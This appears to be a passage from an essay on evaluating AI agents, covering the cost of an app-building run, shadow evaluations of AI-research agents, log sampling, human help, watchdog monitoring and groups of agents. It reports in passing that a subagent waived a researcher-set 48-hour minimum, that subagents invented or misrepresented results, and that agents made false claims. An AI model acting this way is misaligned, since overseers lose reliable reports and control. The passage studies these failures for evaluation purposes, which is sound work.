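The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of the usual 30. Partway through the wait, without anyone suggesting it, the agent handed these checks to subagents (helpers it starts itself) and shortened its memory files. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the higher rate would have cost $8,400.

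One success says little about reliability, but even an unreliable agent can matter if attempts are cheap. The average cost of a success is

cost per success = c / p,

where c is the cost of an attempt and p the chance that it succeeds. At $25 an attempt and p = 0.05, a published app would cost $500, plus whatever the agent spends on waiting. A company couldn't depend on such an agent, but a spammer might find the price acceptable. That is why a single success can be a useful warning, and the researchers told Apple about theirs four weeks before publishing it.

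### Two research questions and their original authors

Kapoor and colleagues planned a new test every one or two months. One of these was the AI research experiment already described, in which agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the agents' answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works without seeing what the original researchers found.

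One question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect that a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. Both agents again used OpenClaw. They had credits for experiments in addition to the $3,000 for model calls. Their six days included an extension.

Ordinary peer review would have been an easier but unreliable test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones. The original authors were better informed than most reviewers, but they knew that an AI had written the papers. Rabanser, who co-wrote the paper on prediction models, was also on the team that ran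 the study.

The paper on personality traits got a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other got a 1. Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, criticized it as "proof by example" because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that none could.

According to the logs, one agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline, and then wrote a paper about the negative result. The other had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Because agents had committed too early in the pilots, the researchers had set a minimum of 48 hours before writing could begin, but let a subagent waive it. Both agents finished with more than half of their money for model calls unspent.

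The agents' own AI reviewers had rejected every draft, often for reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how good the AI reviewers are, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right. Running the two original papers through the same reviewers would be a simple check.

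The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had wrongly predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. Asking for predictions in advance takes little effort and makes it harder for researchers to say afterwards that they had expected the result.

The evidence is stronger than two rejections alone would suggest, because both scores were far below acceptance and the logs show similar mistakes in each run. The researchers also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and found most of the same problems. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days. But two questions can't represent all AI research. The title of the accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended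 AI research*, makes a firmer claim than its subtitle, which refers only to early evidence.

A benchmark can provide more attempts by narrowing the question. For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five published papers, kept their data and scoring code, and removed the method each paper had proposed. An agent had to invent a method and beat the existing ones on the paper's own measures. An agent using GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded in one of 15 evaluations. Other researchers can repeat this test exactly, but the papers were already public, and somebody had already chosen what to improve. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to choose what evidence would answer the question, and they chose badly.

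Kirgis and colleagues contrast their result with the iPhone app and suggest that agents handle engineering better than open-ended research. This is plausible, but the judges differed as much as the tasks did. Apple approved an app with a broken switch, while the researchers graded papers by the standards of a top conference. An experienced app designer might have rejected the app as firmly as Nguyen rejected the paper.

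### How much the logs can show

Long tasks can produce logs of hundreds of millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours, or around two and a half years of full-time work, to read even 100 million tokens (roughly 75 million words). Evaluators therefore read samples or use software to find the interesting parts.

Sampling works well for common behaviour and badly for rare events. If an event occurs k times and the evaluator reads a random fraction f of the log, the chance of missing every occurrence is

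P(miss) = (1 − f)ᵏ.

Someone who reads 1% of the log has a 99% chance of missing a single event such as the invented phone number. If the agent had invented ten numbers at scattered points, the chance of missing all of them would still be about 90%. A search can find rare events, but only if somebody thinks to look for them. "We found no sign of X" therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how they searched and how often the search finds planted examples.

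Reading more of the logs doesn't settle how to interpret them. Kirgis and colleagues discussed the same runs but disagreed about whether their agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or had become locked into early beliefs. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than other failures. To check for this, two people with opposite expectations could separately classify the same sample of events and publish how often they agreed.

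Releasing the logs lets outsiders check the analysis, and Kapoor and colleagues released all of theirs for the iPhone app. But this can conflict with keeping a question new to the agents being tested. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for one of their two questions because the original paper wasn't public yet. Later agents may also find logs that are online, so a model that does better on the same task a year later might be more capable, or it might have found a description of how the last one did it.

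### Recording human help

Open-world evaluators deliberately help agents past obstacles, so readers need to know how much of the result is due to the help. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in. Even their own survey of earlier tests omits some of this help. One table lists the human role in the AI Village as set-up only, although in 2025 organisers and viewers repeatedly corrected the agents, suggested methods and donated money.

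A useful record of human help would include the helper's exact words or action, whether the agent had asked for help, what it did next, and whether the researchers judged the help avoidable. The researchers should write the rule for judging avoidability before the run, because it is easier to judge fairly before knowing whether the agent succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues had to make a similar judgement when they counted the scaffold's crash as a fault of the set-up, and they acknowledge that it was a judgement call.

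Human help also makes an agent's failure more convincing as evidence, and its success less so. In the research study, people fixed a fault in the scaffold, gave the agents another 24 hours, and asked for a more readable draft. The papers were still bad, and the negative result is more convincing because the agents had this help. If the papers had been good, a reader might have wondered whether the agents could have managed without the extra day.

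Kapoor and colleagues also recommend a watchdog agent that reads the main agent's actions as they happen and flags problems. It could have caught the phone number before submission. But if the watchdog corrects the agent, or alerts a person who does, it is helping the agent, and its warnings belong in the same record.

### What changes with a group

Both CRUX tests assigned the task to one main agent that could start subagents, so the tests involved some of the problems of a group. In the research runs, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to check its subagents' work, and it caught all five before they reached the final papers. In the Village, by contrast, no agent had the job of checking whether o3's mailing list existed. Someone who read only the final papers from the research runs would not have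 known about the false reports or the checking.

Rerunning a task without one agent helps show whether the group needed it, but removing agents one at a time can misstate their contributions. Suppose one agent builds an app and another submits it. If either is removed, nothing gets published, so each seems responsible for the whole result. If a third agent could also have submitted the app, removing the second changes nothing, so the second seems to have contributed nothing. To work out each agent's contribution properly, an evaluator would have to run every possible combination of agents several times. N agents form 2ᴺ − 1 possible groups, which is 15 for four agents and 1,023 for ten.

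A group of agents also produces more logs, and the reader has to compare them because any two agents might have influenced each other. Four agents form six pairs, and the 45 agents in Anthropic's search for software flaws form 990. Tekofsky had to compare logs this way to trace the false claim about Heifer. All six recommendations of Kapoor and colleagues remain useful for groups, but each needs an addition.

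| Recommendation | Addition for a group |
| --- | --- |
| State what the test measures | Say whether the claim is about the result or about cooperation |
| Record human help | Note which agents saw it |
| Analyse and release logs | Put all messages and file changes on one timeline, and trace important claims to their source |
| Monitor in real time | Check claims that agents pass on against the original evidence |
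| Do dry runs | Use the full number of agents, since some faults appear only in large groups |
| Report the cost | Give it per agent, and compare with one agent on the whole budget |

Stating the claim is the most useful step for the least effort, because it determines what else the evaluator needs. One run with a full record of human help is enough to show that a group of agents published an app. But to show that the agents succeeded because they cooperated, the evaluator also needs a baseline, however closely they read the logs.

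Cost is hard to report. The survey gives about three billion tokens for Cursor's browser, but Software Improvement Group cites an estimate several thousand times as high. An evaluator who wanted to give a single agent the same budget wouldn't know whether that meant tens of thousands of dollars or millions.

The research study would be a good place for a single-agent baseline. Researchers could run one question five times with subagents and five times without, with up to $3,000 of model calls per run. The original authors would know that an AI had written all ten papers but not which ones came from an agent working alone, so a general dislike of AI writing would affect both sets equally. The calls would cost at most $30,000. Expert time is the bigger obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues say that a review takes days, so ten papers could take one expert a month or more.
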